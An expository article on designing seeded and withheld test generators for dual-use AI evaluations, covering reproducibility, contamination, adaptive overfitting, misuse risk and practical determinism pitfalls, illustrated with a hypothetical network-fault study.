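# Seeded benchmark generators and withheld test generators in dual-use AI research

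## What a dual-use evaluation must disclose and what it must keep secret

A dual-use evaluation tests an AI ability that people can use both to benefit others and to cause harm, such as finding faults in computer networks or knowledge of chemistry and biology. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) observes that AI companies and government institutes publish the results of these tests and cite them in claims about how risky a model is. Other researchers therefore have good reason to check the results. The simplest way to let them is to publish all the test items, answers and code, but this can spoil the test for later models and may give useful material to people who might cause harm.

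Most of these tests are benchmarks, which *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) defines as one or more datasets paired with a metric. The dataset can be a fixed list of questions or the output of a program. A *generator* is a program that turns a starting value, the *seed*, into test items of one kind, called *instances*, along with their answers or checks. The seed fixes every pseudo-random choice the generator makes, so the same code and seed reproduce the same instances, and a new seed gives new ones. Researchers with several generators can derive all the seeds from a single *root seed*.

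Evaluators can keep either a seed or a generator secret. A *held-out seed* is a secret seed for a generator whose code may be public. A *held-out generator* is one whose code stays hidden from the developers and models under test until the *final evaluation* is over. The final evaluation is the run on held-out material, under a fixed plan, after which the system, the test and the analysis are not changed in response to the results.

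### A study of planted network faults

A hypothetical study compares two models, A and B, at finding and repairing planted faults in toy network configurations (the settings that control how devices on a network pass traffic along). The researchers write 12 generators, each of which makes 100 instances of one kind of fault. One might give two machines the same address; another might put two filter rules in the wrong order, so that the stricter rule never takes effect. The researchers publish eight of the generators and withhold four, so 400 of the 1,200 instances come from code that neither the models nor their developers have had access to.

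Fault-finding is dual-use because the same misplaced rule that an administrator wants to correct can let an intruder in. In 2026 intruders broke into student accounts at the College Board, the US nonprofit that runs the SAT college entrance exam. WFTV's *Nonprofit that runs the SAT* reports the College Board's preliminary finding that they had used "sophisticated AI tools". Monitorul de Galati's *College Board confirmă o breşă de securitate care a expus datele elevilor*, a regional newspaper's account of the same attack, concludes that companies have to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

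Asking the models for repairs tilts the study towards defence, but finding faults takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair or exploit them. The generators are also dual-use. A program that can generate any number of faulty configurations, each with an automatic check, is useful for training a fault-finder for either purpose. The danger is slight with toy networks but grows as the configurations come to resemble real ones.

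### What a reader may want to check

Checking a result can mean reproducing it or replicating it. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines *reproducibility* as getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions, and *replicability* as getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question, each with its own data.

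To reproduce the network study, a reader reruns the same test, which requires the generator code, the seeds, the exact model versions, the prompts and the scoring script. To replicate it, another team writes its own generators for network faults and checks whether A still beats B. That team needs to know what the researchers counted as a fault, how hard the instances were, what help the models had and how the scoring worked, but it doesn't need the original instances. Replication may also be a matter of degree, as the National Academies point out. If A led by ten points in the original study and leads by four in the new test, the finding has partly held up.

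Neither exercise shows whether the researchers chose the test or the analysis after they saw the scores. Suppose they had written 20 generators, run both models on all of them, and kept the 12 on which A did best. Anyone could re-run those 12 and get exactly the published numbers. Selecting among analyses causes the same problem. If A and B are equally able, and each of ten independent analyses has a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. (Analyses of the same data are rarely independent, which changes the figure but doesn't remove the problem.) A sceptical reader needs evidence of when the researchers made their choices. A preregistration, a time-stamped plan lodged before the data exist, provides this for the analysis. A commitment, a published cryptographic value that fixes secret material in advance, provides it for the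 held-out generators.

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites a report that Meta tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between anonymous answers, and published only the strongest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, prevents such selective publication by contract. Under its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), NIST publishes all results under the participant's name, and a participant can withdraw without a record only before NIST has received its software.

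### How disclosure does harm

Re-running a test takes its full content, and publishing that content can do harm in three ways which have surprisingly little in common.

*Contamination* is the exposure of a model to test content, or close variants of it, before the test. *Benchmarking is Broken* describes how public datasets get into training data, deliberately or by accident. The model can then memorise items without acquiring the skill being tested. Truong and colleagues repeat an observation that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces but none out of ten recent ones. The sample is small, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance. Testing can also cause contamination, because every call to a commercial model over the internet gives the provider the full text of the item, which the provider may log.

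Researchers can counter contamination with fresh test material. A new seed produces instances the model has not seen, and a held-out generator produces a new kind of fault. A leak after the final evaluation cannot raise the scores a fixed model has already earned, but it can contaminate the test for later models, so the items have to stay secret for as long as researchers plan to reuse them. Students told the Los Angeles Times in *Taking the SAT is hard enough* (2018) that the College Board had reused an SAT form from the previous October and that reading answers for it were already online. The College Board declined to comment on their specific allegations.

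*Adaptive overfitting*, the fitting of a system or method to a test through repeated feedback from its scores, can happen without a leak. Suppose the developer of model A may submit to the four held-out generators as often as it likes, and tries 20 versions of its prompt, each of which would solve half of such instances in the long run. On 400 instances, the standard error of a score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will on average be about 4.7 points too high. Without having seen any of the instances, the developer would then report nearly 55% for a system whose long-run score is 50%.

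Limiting the feedback helps where more secrecy would not have, because the instances were secret all along. NIST's face recognition test has no closing date, and *Face Technology Evaluations* (NIST, 2016) limits developers in its main tracks to one submission every four calendar months. The first reason given in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) is "To limit the rate at which developers can tune to the test data". The network study can be stricter, because it needs only one final evaluation. After that run nobody can change anything in response to the scores, so the harm cannot occur unless the researchers reopen the test.

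*Misuse* involves people who may have no interest in the scores. Someone who wants to train a tool for break-ins can use an instance whether or not it is fresh and however often a developer has seen its results, and a new seed would only give that person more to practise on. The remedies are to leave out the dangerous part or to release it only to approved people under stated conditions, which is known as managed access. McCaslin and colleagues, whose reporting standard covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommend that developers omit sensitive details from the public report where necessary, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that party in the report.

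The risk of misuse continues after the final evaluation. It fades when the material stops giving an attacker an advantage, perhaps because network owners have repaired that kind of fault or because equally good material is easy to find elsewhere. For some material, that may never happen. If researchers do not plan to test another model with a held-out generator after the final evaluation, misuse is the only reason left to withhold it. That reason is weak for a generator that gives two toy machines the same address, but it could remain for years after the study if the generator planted faults common in working hospital networks.

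### Private content and public design

As a general rule, Truong and colleagues want a benchmark's content kept private and regularly renewed, and its design made fully public. *Content* is the questions or prompts, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and the procedure for combining item scores into one number. *Design* is the construct, meaning the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, and the evidence that its scores measure it.

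Part of their case for private content comes from economics. They treat evaluation as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The benchmark's maker sets a function *f* that turns a model *x* into a reward, and the developer then spends resources adapting *x*, either by improving the model or by gaming the test. Braverman and Garg, whose work they borrow, found that some randomness in *f* is necessary for the best balance between accuracy and the resources spent on gaming. A hidden test set that changes from run to run provides this randomness. Ederer, Holden and Meyer studied hidden weights instead. A developer who does not know which measures will count most has to spread its effort over all of them. But in other economic models, secrecy can make an evaluation less accurate when the evaluator does not know what developers believe about the hidden rule,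 and developers who pool their scores may be able to infer what a fixed test contains.

These are theorems about simplified agents, and a recent simulation gives them only partial support. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) modelled 13 benchmarks and found that private holdouts helped unevenly, with three benchmarks doing worse under fully private than fully public testing. It traces this to a mismatch between the skills that the public and private versions reward, but does not test whether real benchmarks have the same flaw. The network study could have it. If the four held-out generators require different skills from the eight public ones, lower scores on the held-out ones need not mean contamination.

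The SAT is Truong and colleagues' main precedent. The College Board keeps live questions confidential but publishes the test's design in detail. *Assessment Framework for the Digital SAT Suite* (2022) sets out the skills tested, the distribution of questions among them, sample questions and the supporting research. In it, the College Board also promises each student a "highly comparable but unique version of the test", which is close to what a generator produces from a new seed.

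The SAT draws on a stock of questions, hundreds of thousands of them according to the College Board. In SBS News' *디지털로 바뀐 미 SAT서 부정행위 의심…중국 사이트서 문제 거래*, a Korean summary of a New York Times report, a tutor says that questions still in use have leaked over several years and that some appeared in recent digital tests. The College Board replied that cheating is very rare and that scores have stayed stable. A generator has no such stock to leak, but anyone who obtains a held-out generator's code can make as many instances as they like.

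Some SAT content also becomes public eventually. New York law, as reproduced in Justia's *Disclosure of Test Contents* (2023), exempts the SAT from its general filing rules as long as the College Board discloses a set number of used forms each year. That number is four if it holds seven or more regular sittings in the state. The statute still defines a regular sitting as a paper-and-pencil one.

NIST is stricter about keeping test content secret. It tests face recognition software on images that developers have not seen, and often keeps those images secret after the evaluation. It publishes its protocols and error rates, including rates for particular groups of people. Developers also get a few validation images, which Grother and colleagues say serve only to confirm that the software gives identical outputs at NIST and at the developer's own site. This small check reveals nothing about the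 test images, and the eight public generators can serve the same purpose in the network study.

Public design may not be the reason people trust NIST. Truong and colleagues rate the openness of its design as only moderate and trust in it as high, and they attribute that trust to its standing as a government body with no commercial stake in the outcome. The ratings are their own judgements; they did not measure trust. A company or university group that ran the network study could not count on the same standing.

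If a test is entirely private, outsiders cannot tell whether it measures what its maker claims, study the errors or confirm that no model has seen the items. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, also raises the question of how anyone can audit the quality of hidden items. The tester may also have a conflict of interest. Scale AI runs SEAL, a set of rankings based on unpublished tests, and also supplies training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues point out that the test tasks may resemble the tasks in that data, which would favour Scale AI's clients even if no questions leaked. Supporters of fully private benchmarks answer that a model cannot train on a test it has never seen, an argument made in a 2026 session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Keeping a test private does prevent contamination, at least until the test is first run over the internet, but it does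 not remove the conflict of interest.

The network study should amend the rule of private content and public design by publishing its scoring. Truong and colleagues class the matching rule and the aggregation procedure as content to be hidden, but elsewhere they include scoring criteria in the design that should be open. Readers who cannot see how 400 passes and failures become one number cannot rule out that the researchers chose the formula after seeing the results. A developer who knows the formula gains little if the checks are sound, since the model still has to repair the network. McCaslin and colleagues list much of what else should be public: the number and type of items, the model versions, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and an example item with a response. The researchers can publish all of this and still withhold the code and instances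 of the four held-out generators, provided that the example comes from one of the eight public generators.

Before running the final evaluation, the researchers must write the generators, choose what to hold out, preregister the hypotheses and analysis, and publish commitments to the withheld material. Afterwards they decide what to release, when and to whom, and document the benchmark in a data card, a structured account of what it contains, how they made it, its limits and who may use it.

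## Writing a generator that others can re-run from a seed

To reproduce the network study, a reader has to make each generator pick the same devices, links and faults. This is possible because a fixed rule produces the "random" numbers that determine those picks.

### How a seed fixes a sequence

A pseudo-random number generator, or *stream* for short, stores a number called its state. To produce each random value, it applies a fixed rule that turns the state into an output and a new state. A toy rule multiplies the state by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16, using the result as both the output and the new state. With 7 as the seed, or starting state, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on, every time and on any computer.

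Real streams have far larger states, which a short seed has to fill. The Mersenne Twister, a widely used stream, has a state of 624 integers. NumPy is a Python library for numerical work, and its *Parallel random number generation* warns against setting the last of those integers to the seed and the rest to zero. The stream behaves badly with so many zeros, and neighbouring seeds such as 12345 and 12346 give very similar sequences. NumPy mixes the seed first, so that changing any one bit of it has about a 50% chance of changing each bit of the result.

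If the programmer supplies no seed, most libraries take an unpredictable starting value from the operating system and do not record it. Nobody can then rebuild the test without the saved instance files. If instance 57 crashes the scoring script, a researcher can open its file but cannot watch the generator make it again. An auditor also cannot tell whether 100 unseeded files are all that the researchers made or a favourable selection. With the seed and the code, the auditor can rebuild instances 0 to 99 and check that none is missing, provided the researchers fixed the root seed before running any model.

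### From one root seed to 1,200 instances

Each instance needs its own seed, and a hash function can derive them all from the root seed. It turns any input into a number of fixed length. The same input always gives the same number, and a slightly different input gives an unrelated one. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces 256 bits. The whole procedure takes ten lines:

```
for each generator g, and for i from 0 to 99:
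    for attempt from 0 to 49:
        seed = SHA-256(encode(root_seed, g.name, g.version, i, attempt))
        rng = new_stream(seed)            # nothing else draws from it
        instance, answer = g.build(rng)
        if instance fails its checks and solver(instance) passes them: stop trying
    if all 50 attempts failed: report an error and halt
    write instance and answer to files
    add each file's name and SHA-256 to the manifest
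sort the manifest by file name and save it
```

The `encode` step joins the five parts with separators. Without them, instance 1 on attempt 12 and instance 11 on attempt 2 would both end in 112 and get the same seed.

Programmers often skip the hashing and add the instance number to the root seed, which NumPy's documentation marks as unsafe. Suppose developers practise on 100 instances per generator from root seed 1000, and the researchers run the final evaluation with root seed 1001. The practice seeds run from 1000 to 1099 and the evaluation seeds from 1001 to 1100, so 99 of each generator's 100 evaluation instances repeat practice instances.

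MASEval's *Seeding* documents a working version of the hashed scheme in a software library for running benchmarks. The library derives each seed by applying SHA-256 to the global seed, the task, the repetition and the name of the component that needs the seed. Anyone who installs the library can check its output against the examples in MASEval's *Seeding for Reproducibility*. In those examples, the component "agent" in the first repetition of "task_1" gets the seed 778051139 when the global seed is 0 and 1297896250 when it is 1.

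MASEval's sample code keeps only 31 bits of the hash. That is enough to avoid accidental collisions in a study of this size, since the chance that any two of 1,200 instances share a seed is about 1 in 3,000. But it is too short to keep the instances secret, because there are only about 2.1 billion possible seeds. If a public generator builds 1,000 toy networks a second on each processor, 100 processors could produce every possible instance in about six hours. NumPy recommends a root seed of 128 random bits, mainly because people choose numbers badly. It estimates the chance of a collision among *n* streams at about *n*² × 2⁻¹²⁸, or roughly 4 × 10⁻³³ for 1,200. The instance seeds should also be at least 128 bits long.

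Even with good seeds, a generator can leak its answers if two parts of it start separate random streams from the same seed. For example, the code that lays out the network may pick a device to be the gateway, and the code that plants the fault may pick a device to break. If both start from the instance seed and draw from the same list, they pick the same device every time, and a model can score well by always naming the gateway as the broken device. The source code of tabench, another benchmark, prevents this by giving each source of randomness its own stream. In the network study, the researchers can do the same by adding the word "layout" or "fault" to the input of the hash.

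### Checking, redrawing and recording

Some random draws will produce a useless instance. For example, two filter rules in the wrong order do no harm if no traffic matches either of them, and a fault may cut off the only device from which it can be repaired. The generator therefore runs the network's checks before and after a reference solver repairs the configuration. The checks must fail before the repair and pass after it. The reference solver is a program that finds and fixes this kind of fault without seeing the answer.

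*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 851 task templates for teams of AI agents, shows the problem with leaving this out. For each of the 90 tasks on their leaderboard, the researchers looked for a solution that the scoring script would accept, and they found one for 58. For 11 of the others, the best attempt passed at least 90% of the checks, but none passed them all. Those tasks may be very hard, or their scripts may contain a check that nothing can pass. The 58 solutions came from earlier runs by language models, so a task counted as solvable only if some model had already solved it. With a solver written by someone who knows how the fault is planted, the test of whether a task is solvable doesn't depend on what current models can do.

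When an instance fails, the generator raises the attempt number by one and hashes again, though fifty failures in a row almost certainly mean a bug. Every machine computes the same new seed, so every machine rejects the same draws and produces the same replacement, provided the solver behaves the same everywhere. The solver's limit should therefore be set in steps rather than seconds, because a fast machine might solve an instance in ten seconds when a slow one would run out of time. A solver that reaches its limit on large networks will remove the hardest instances, so the researchers should report how many draws each generator rejected.

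The manifest lists every file with its hash. If one character in a configuration file changes, that file's hash no longer matches. A single hash of the manifest covers all the files. The researchers can publish the manifest for the eight public generators immediately. Plain hashes of the four held-out generators would let outsiders test guesses about their contents, so commitments add a secret random value, called a salt.

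### Why one instance must not alter the others

A simpler program would seed one random stream at the start and generate all the instances from it in turn. If instance 0 used 40 numbers, instance 1 would begin at the 41st. Adding one device to instance 0 might then take two more draws, which would change every later instance even if its code had not changed. Inserting a new instance in the middle of the set would also change the instances after it.

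If each instance has its own seed, researchers can add instance 100 without changing a byte of instances 0 to 99, so scores on those 100 remain comparable. They can also rebuild instance 57 without first building the 57 before it. If instance 57 turns out to be faulty after the models have run, they can drop it and keep the other results.

Deriving each component's seed from its name is safer than deriving it from its position. NumPy can split a stream into numbered children, but each child's numbers depend on its place in the tree, so inserting a generator at the front of the list would change the numbers for all those behind it. MASEval derives each seed from a name, so adding or removing a component leaves the other seeds unchanged.

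Because the hash includes the version number, correcting even a small error in a generator and raising its version replaces all 100 of its instances, but not those of the other 11 generators. Replacing them all is usually desirable before the final evaluation, since old and corrected instances can then no longer be confused. Once scores exist, it is better to keep the old version and publish a list of the faulty instances.

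### What breaks exact regeneration

The same seed can still produce different output if anything else influences the generator. The most common cause is probably shared random state. Python and many other languages provide a random-number stream that every part of a program can use, and a plotting or logging tool may draw from it without the programmer knowing. An instance can then change depending on whether it is built alone or after others, or when someone adds an unrelated library. The remedy is to pass each instance's own stream to every function that needs it, and to search the code for calls to the shared one.

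Errors from unordered collections are harder to spot because the random numbers are still correct. Python can list a set of names in a different order each time the program starts, so a random draw of the third device might return a router in one run and a printer in the next. Two builds within one run match, but a build after a restart can differ, even on the same machine. File listings can also vary in order between machines. Sorting every collection before choosing from it or writing it out fixes both problems.

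Parallel workers can make a generator's output depend on timing. If eight workers share one random stream, the order of their draws depends on which workers run faster. If each worker has its own stream and takes the next instance from a queue, the instance's contents depend on which worker took it. Either way, the output is stable with a single worker but changes with the number of workers, and often between identical runs. The fix is to seed each instance rather than each worker, and to sort the results before saving them.

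Floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions, carry rounding errors that depend on the order of the arithmetic. In the usual format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. If a generator adds a link whenever a total exceeds 0.6, two machines that sum in different orders can disagree about whether to add it. The extra link uses another random number, so the rest of the instance differs too. NumPy's *Compatibility policy* warns of edge cases like this between processors, and of a function for drawing correlated values that can return "completely different (but equally valid!)" results when a different build of NumPy does the underlying matrix calculation. Typically, each machine reproduces its own results and the two machines agree on most instances, but a few instances are entirely different. A generator can avoid the problem by using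 whole numbers. For example, it can give links capacities in whole megabits, and can make an event 30% likely by drawing an integer from 0 to 99 and testing whether it is below 30.

When a library update breaks reproducibility, every instance matches until the day of the upgrade. In 2008 a NumPy user wanted the simulations behind a scientific publication to be exactly repeatable years later, and NumPy adopted a policy of giving the same random numbers in every version. *NEP 19 — Random number generator policy* (Kern, 2018) set out the plan that replaced this policy. In the draft, Kern admitted that the old policy "overpromises compatibility", because the same version built on another platform could already give different numbers.

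NumPy now guarantees the same sequence only for the same calls on the same build, in the same environment and on the same machine. Feature releases may change the numbers, and five single draws need not match one request for five. The guarantee is stronger for the low-level streams that supply raw bits, so a generator can draw from one of those and use a few lines of its own code to turn the bits into choices. Pinning the exact version of every library and packaging them with the code in a container, a sealed copy of the software environment, also helps. Kim and colleagues pin the dependencies in their containers by hash. The advice about whole numbers still applies because a container does not fix the processor.

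Generators often write the system date into log entries, file headers and security certificates, so the same seed produces different files on different days. Worse, a certificate that was valid when the researchers built the instance may have expired by the time a reader rebuilds it, which adds a second fault that is not in the answer key. The generator should take a fixed date as a setting, and the test environment should set its clock to the same date.

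### When to archive the output

A seed cannot reliably reproduce text that a commercial language model wrote. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had several models write test items in batches, using a setting that left some of the wording to chance. After each batch, their program identified which topics and formats were still missing and requested more, so a different early reply would have changed the later requests. The process produced 16,669 items, of which 14,893 passed the filters. Someone who repeated it with the same prompts would get a similar collection but not an identical one, and might not get even that once a provider had retired one of the models.

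The researchers must save such items and treat them as fixed input. In the network study, a language model could write 300 complaints from imaginary users ("nobody on the second floor can print"). The researchers would check them, store them with their hashes and use the seed to pick one for each instance. They should also keep the prompts, the model's exact version and the rejected drafts, so that others can see how they chose the complaints.

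The same applies to pages copied from live websites, the output of software whose licence may run out, and simulations that give different results on different hardware. When the files are small, there is little reason to choose between archiving and regenerating them. Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) released both the generator and a ready-made set of evaluation images for *Sophon*, a test of spatial reasoning with computer-made images. People can use the archive to run the same test when the generator no longer works, and can check the generator to see where the archived images came from. The 1,200 toy configurations would take up a few megabytes, so the network study should keep both and restrict access to the held-out part of the archive. If a rebuilt file differs from the archived one, the archived one counts, because the models were tested on it.

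### The model's own seed

Language models also use random numbers. A model writes its answer one token, or small piece of text, at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A *sampling seed* fixes the draws. A setting called temperature controls how random they are, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token.

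The sampling seed should vary independently of the generator's seed. If one number set both, changing it would change the test and the randomness in the model's sampling together. Kim and colleagues ran 27 combinations of models on 25 tasks with three seeds each, and 28.9% of the combination-task pairs flipped between pass and fail. In their benchmark, a new seed makes new files, and the models ran on commercial services that can vary from one run to the next. The result therefore shows that rankings from one seed are fragile, but not how much of the flipping came from the files. Repeated runs on the same files would separate the effect of the files from the variation between runs.

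Not every provider accepts a sampling seed. According to an undated MASEval table that may no longer be accurate, Google's service accepts one, OpenAI's accepts one without guaranteeing identical output, and Anthropic's accepts none. Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical output either. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and how they are grouped can change the order in which numbers are added, with the same rounding effects as before. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference determines which is chosen, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. The provider may also update the model without changing its name, or alter a filter or a hidden instruction.

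An outsider can't easily tell these causes apart. Gazak and colleagues found that Grok-4.20, a commercial model, kept giving the same answer to different questions at temperature 0. Raising the temperature recovered part of the lost score, but they could not explain the rest because they could not see the provider's servers. When they ran models themselves, they were able to find causes such as a popular serving program that silently left out some of the layers they had trained.

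The researchers in the network study can't make a hosted model repeatable, but they can record enough for others to understand a difference. For every call they should log:

- the instance's number and file hash, and the full prompt;
- the model version that the provider reports, with any identifier for the request or the server setup;
- the temperature, length limit, sampling seed and other settings;
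- the date and time, the raw answer, every tool call, and any errors or retries.

A reader with these logs can rebuild the instances and rescore the stored answers, and the instances and scores should match the originals exactly. A fresh run of the model should match only roughly. Suppose model A has a 90% chance of solving each of 200 held-out instances and a 10% chance of solving each of the other 200. Its average score is 50%, and the difference between two runs on identical files has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.09 / 400), or about 2.1 percentage points. A reader who gets 48% where the researchers got 50% is therefore seeing normal variation between runs.

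Re-scoring stored answers requires the scoring environment as well as the script. When Kim and colleagues re-scored the saved work of 40 sessions with human participants, one of the checks depended on a container they could not fully reproduce offline. None of the 11 sessions by all-human teams passed every check. Kim and colleagues treat that zero as a lower bound and rely on the share of checks passed instead.

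### A test on a second machine

Kim and colleagues state that their generators "produce byte-identical workspaces across machines". A workspace is the folder of files that the agents have to repair. Each generator uses its seed to set details such as configuration values, field names and the location of the bug. The pinned containers make the claim plausible, but Kim and colleagues report neither a manifest of hashes nor a comparison between two machines, so a reader has to trust the claim or test it.

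The code is public, and TeamBench's website gives the commands for downloading it and running a task with seed 0. The command for running a task also calls a commercial model, which this test doesn't need. A stranger with two computers could proceed as follows:

1. Download one fixed release, build every instance for seed 0 and save a sorted list of file names and SHA-256 hashes.
2. Restart the program on the same machine, build everything again and compare the lists.
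3. Build the instances in reverse order, then with eight workers, then a few of them singly, comparing after each change.
4. Set the clock forward by a month and repeat.
5. Build the same release on a second machine with a different make of processor, first in the container and then with freshly installed libraries.
6. Build with seed 1 and confirm that the files now differ from those for seed 0.

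Changing one condition at a time limits the possible causes of a mismatch. If step 2 fails, the likely cause is unordered collections. If the container build in step 5 is the first to fail, and only on a few instances, the tester should check for fractions. Comparing the first pair of differing files line by line will often reveal other causes.

Step 6 guards against passes that don't test the seed. According to the website, a handful of the templates adapted from real bug reports are fixed files that do not vary with the seed. They should pass every comparison, so the tester should count them separately. She should also build every instance rather than a sample. If 100 randomly chosen instances all match, then at 95% confidence up to 3% of the full set could still fail to match, which is about 27 of this benchmark's 931 instances.

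In the network study, outsiders can run this test on the eight public generators from the first day. The researchers must test the four held-out generators themselves, or ask a colleague bound to secrecy to do it, before they publish their commitments. Fixing an unsorted list or a stray date after that would mean changing files they had promised not to change.

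## Choosing whether to hold out seeds or whole generators

The network study keeps the code of four generators secret, which takes more work than the alternatives. For example, one generator puts two filter rules in the wrong order. The researchers could run it once to make 100 faulty configurations, keep the files secret and give the same 100 to every model. They could publish the code and keep only the seed secret. Or they could hide the code as well, so that developers don't know the test includes misordered rules. Each choice leaves developers with different material to train on, so a good score means something different in each case.

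### A fixed set of secret items

A fixed set of private test items is the simplest to run. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, has a public leaderboard but keeps its test items private, publishing only a few examples that are not in the live test. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate, publishes one set of items for development and keeps a second set private.

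Developers can train on the published examples and on similar ones they collect or write. If the test set has stayed secret, a good score shows that the model can solve items it has not memorised, but only items like those in the set. People can check every item by hand and include questions that no program could generate, such as whether a translation sounds natural.

The drawback is that a leak is permanent. Anyone who obtains the files has the whole test, and a commercial provider has it after the first run over the internet. *AgentFairBench* includes a canary, a distinctive string that may later reveal whether a model has trained on the files, but it can't prevent a leak. *AgentFairBench* claims to protect against contamination but not every form of gaming, and only for entries that its maintainers can re-run.

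*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five types of contamination and argues that a private test set addresses only one of them. Another type arises during the run, for example when an agent with web access finds the answer online, so nobody can rule it out when the benchmark is released. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that this inflates scores even on benchmarks that were clean when they were built. The network study can avoid this problem by giving the models' tools no internet access. The five-way classification is still rough, since two outside coders who applied it from a fixed manual often disagreed.

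### Secret seeds for a public generator

With a public generator, developers can make as many practice configurations as they like, with answers. They could train a model on a million examples of misordered filter rules, though they can't memorise the test, because its files don't exist until the researchers run the generator with a secret seed. A good score therefore shows that the model can handle new addresses, devices and layouts in a kind of fault it may have practised exhaustively. The seed is the only part that can leak, and the researchers can easily replace it.

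*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) describes such a design in detail. The benchmark has 41 task families from eight areas of electrical power engineering, such as calculating fault currents, setting protective relays and scheduling the generators in a small grid. An agent reads a task file and writes a structured solution. A program then recomputes the physics and checks whether the solution is *feasible*, meaning that it breaks no hard limit. Infeasible solutions score 0, and feasible ones score up to 1 depending on how close they come to the best solution that a reference solver found.

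Each family has one public case and a generator that uses a private seed to redraw the numbers in it, such as the loads or the location of a fault. The generator keeps a draw only if the reference solver can still solve it, the scoring program accepts that solution as feasible, and no small change to the solution scores higher. The last check matters because every score is relative to the reference solution. The generator replaces failed draws much as in the network study.

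To test the generators, Trashchenkov drew eight variants of every family. All 328 were feasible and differed from their public cases. In 40 families, the eight variants also differed from one another. In the remaining family, the agent has to locate a faulty section of line, and there are so few sections that the eight draws produced only four distinct variants. The network study could easily have the same problem, because a generator may have thousands of possible addresses but only three or four places to put the fault.

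In June 2026 three agents attempted all 41 public cases and one new held-out case from each family. A solution is *perfect* if it scored exactly 1.

| Agent and model | Public: feasible | Public: perfect | Public: mean | Held-out: feasible | Held-out: perfect | Held-out: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40 | 38 | 0.973 | 41 | 40 | 0.995 |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 40 | 39 | 0.973 | 41 | 41 | 1.000 |
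| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Flash (free tier) | 39 | 39 | 0.951 | 40 | 39 | 0.973 |

No agent scored higher on the public cases, as agents that had memorised them should have. This is weak evidence against contamination, because agents that solve nearly everything have little to gain from memory. The benchmark was also new, so models had had little time to train on it. Trashchenkov therefore argues that the generators will become useful later, as the public cases age. The results in the table are also too imprecise to rank the leading agents, since even a perfect record on 41 cases is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 7%.

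The held-out cases exposed a bug in the scoring program. On one case, all three agents correctly named the same faulty section, but the program marked them wrong because of an off-by-one error. The reference solver used the same function, so its answer matched the program's and the case passed every acceptance check. Trashchenkov now recommends treating any task that every agent fails in the same way as a possible defect until someone has inspected it. Inspection is harder when the generator is secret, since outsiders cannot look at it. The researchers in the network study should make sure that the reference solver and the scoring script share no code. They can also test the four held-out generators on a few unrelated models that run on their own machines.

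Trashchenkov publishes only overall results for the held-out cases, because an agent's solution to a case, or the scoring program's output for it, would give away the answer. Once the operator reveals a seed, the next round needs a new one. Whoever chooses the seed could also try several and keep a favourable one, so a later check has to rule this out.

All 41 held-out cases come from families that anyone can study and practise on. The results therefore measure how well the agents handle new numbers, but not how well they would handle a new family.

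### How much a new seed changes

TeamBench also reserves seeds, publishing seeds 0 to 2 for development and keeping seeds 5 and above for a hidden leaderboard. Kim and colleagues compared the two groups across 50 tasks and found that 72% of the held-out workspaces differed from their public counterparts in every file, but the mean Jaccard similarity between them was still 0.71, with a spread of 0.23.

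Jaccard similarity is the number of elements that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. If two configurations have 100 distinct lines each and share 83, they have 117 distinct lines in total, and their similarity is 83/117, or 0.71.

The two results are compatible because changing one character makes a file different but leaves almost all of its text the same. Kim and colleagues do not specify which elements they compared, but they were probably lines or words. They can't have been whole files, because workspaces with no file in common would then have a similarity of 0, and the mean could be no higher than 0.28 even if all the others were identical.

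Whether 0.71 is too high depends on which text is shared. Shared standard headers do no harm, but if a new seed changes the device names and leaves the repair the same, a model that remembers the repair will pass. Kim and colleagues warn that new seeds make it harder to memorise exact values but do not remove "semantic contamination". The researchers in the network study could measure this by replacing every name and address in a repair with a placeholder, then counting how many of the 100 new repairs still match an old one.

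They could also reserve some values for the test. Two seeds that draw from the same list of 20 device types will often pick the same type, so a new seed doesn't guarantee new values. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) avoided this when they used ten generators to train a small language model on a security task. The training and validation instances came from the same generators but drew on separate pools of values. For one setting, the training pool had 24 options and the validation pool had three different ones. A later audit found no overlap.

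As training went on, the model's success rate stayed high on the training instances but fell on the validation instances under all four reward schemes tested. Under one scheme, the validation success rate fell from 90% to 75%. The kinds of task had not changed, so the model was presumably overfitting to the training values. Normann and colleagues used the validation results to decide which version of the model to keep.

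### Secret generators

If the code is secret too, developers can still train on the eight public generators, the published description of the test and any other network faults they can find. But they can't deliberately practise on the four withheld kinds of fault, so a good score is evidence that the model's skill carries over to kinds nobody prepared it for.

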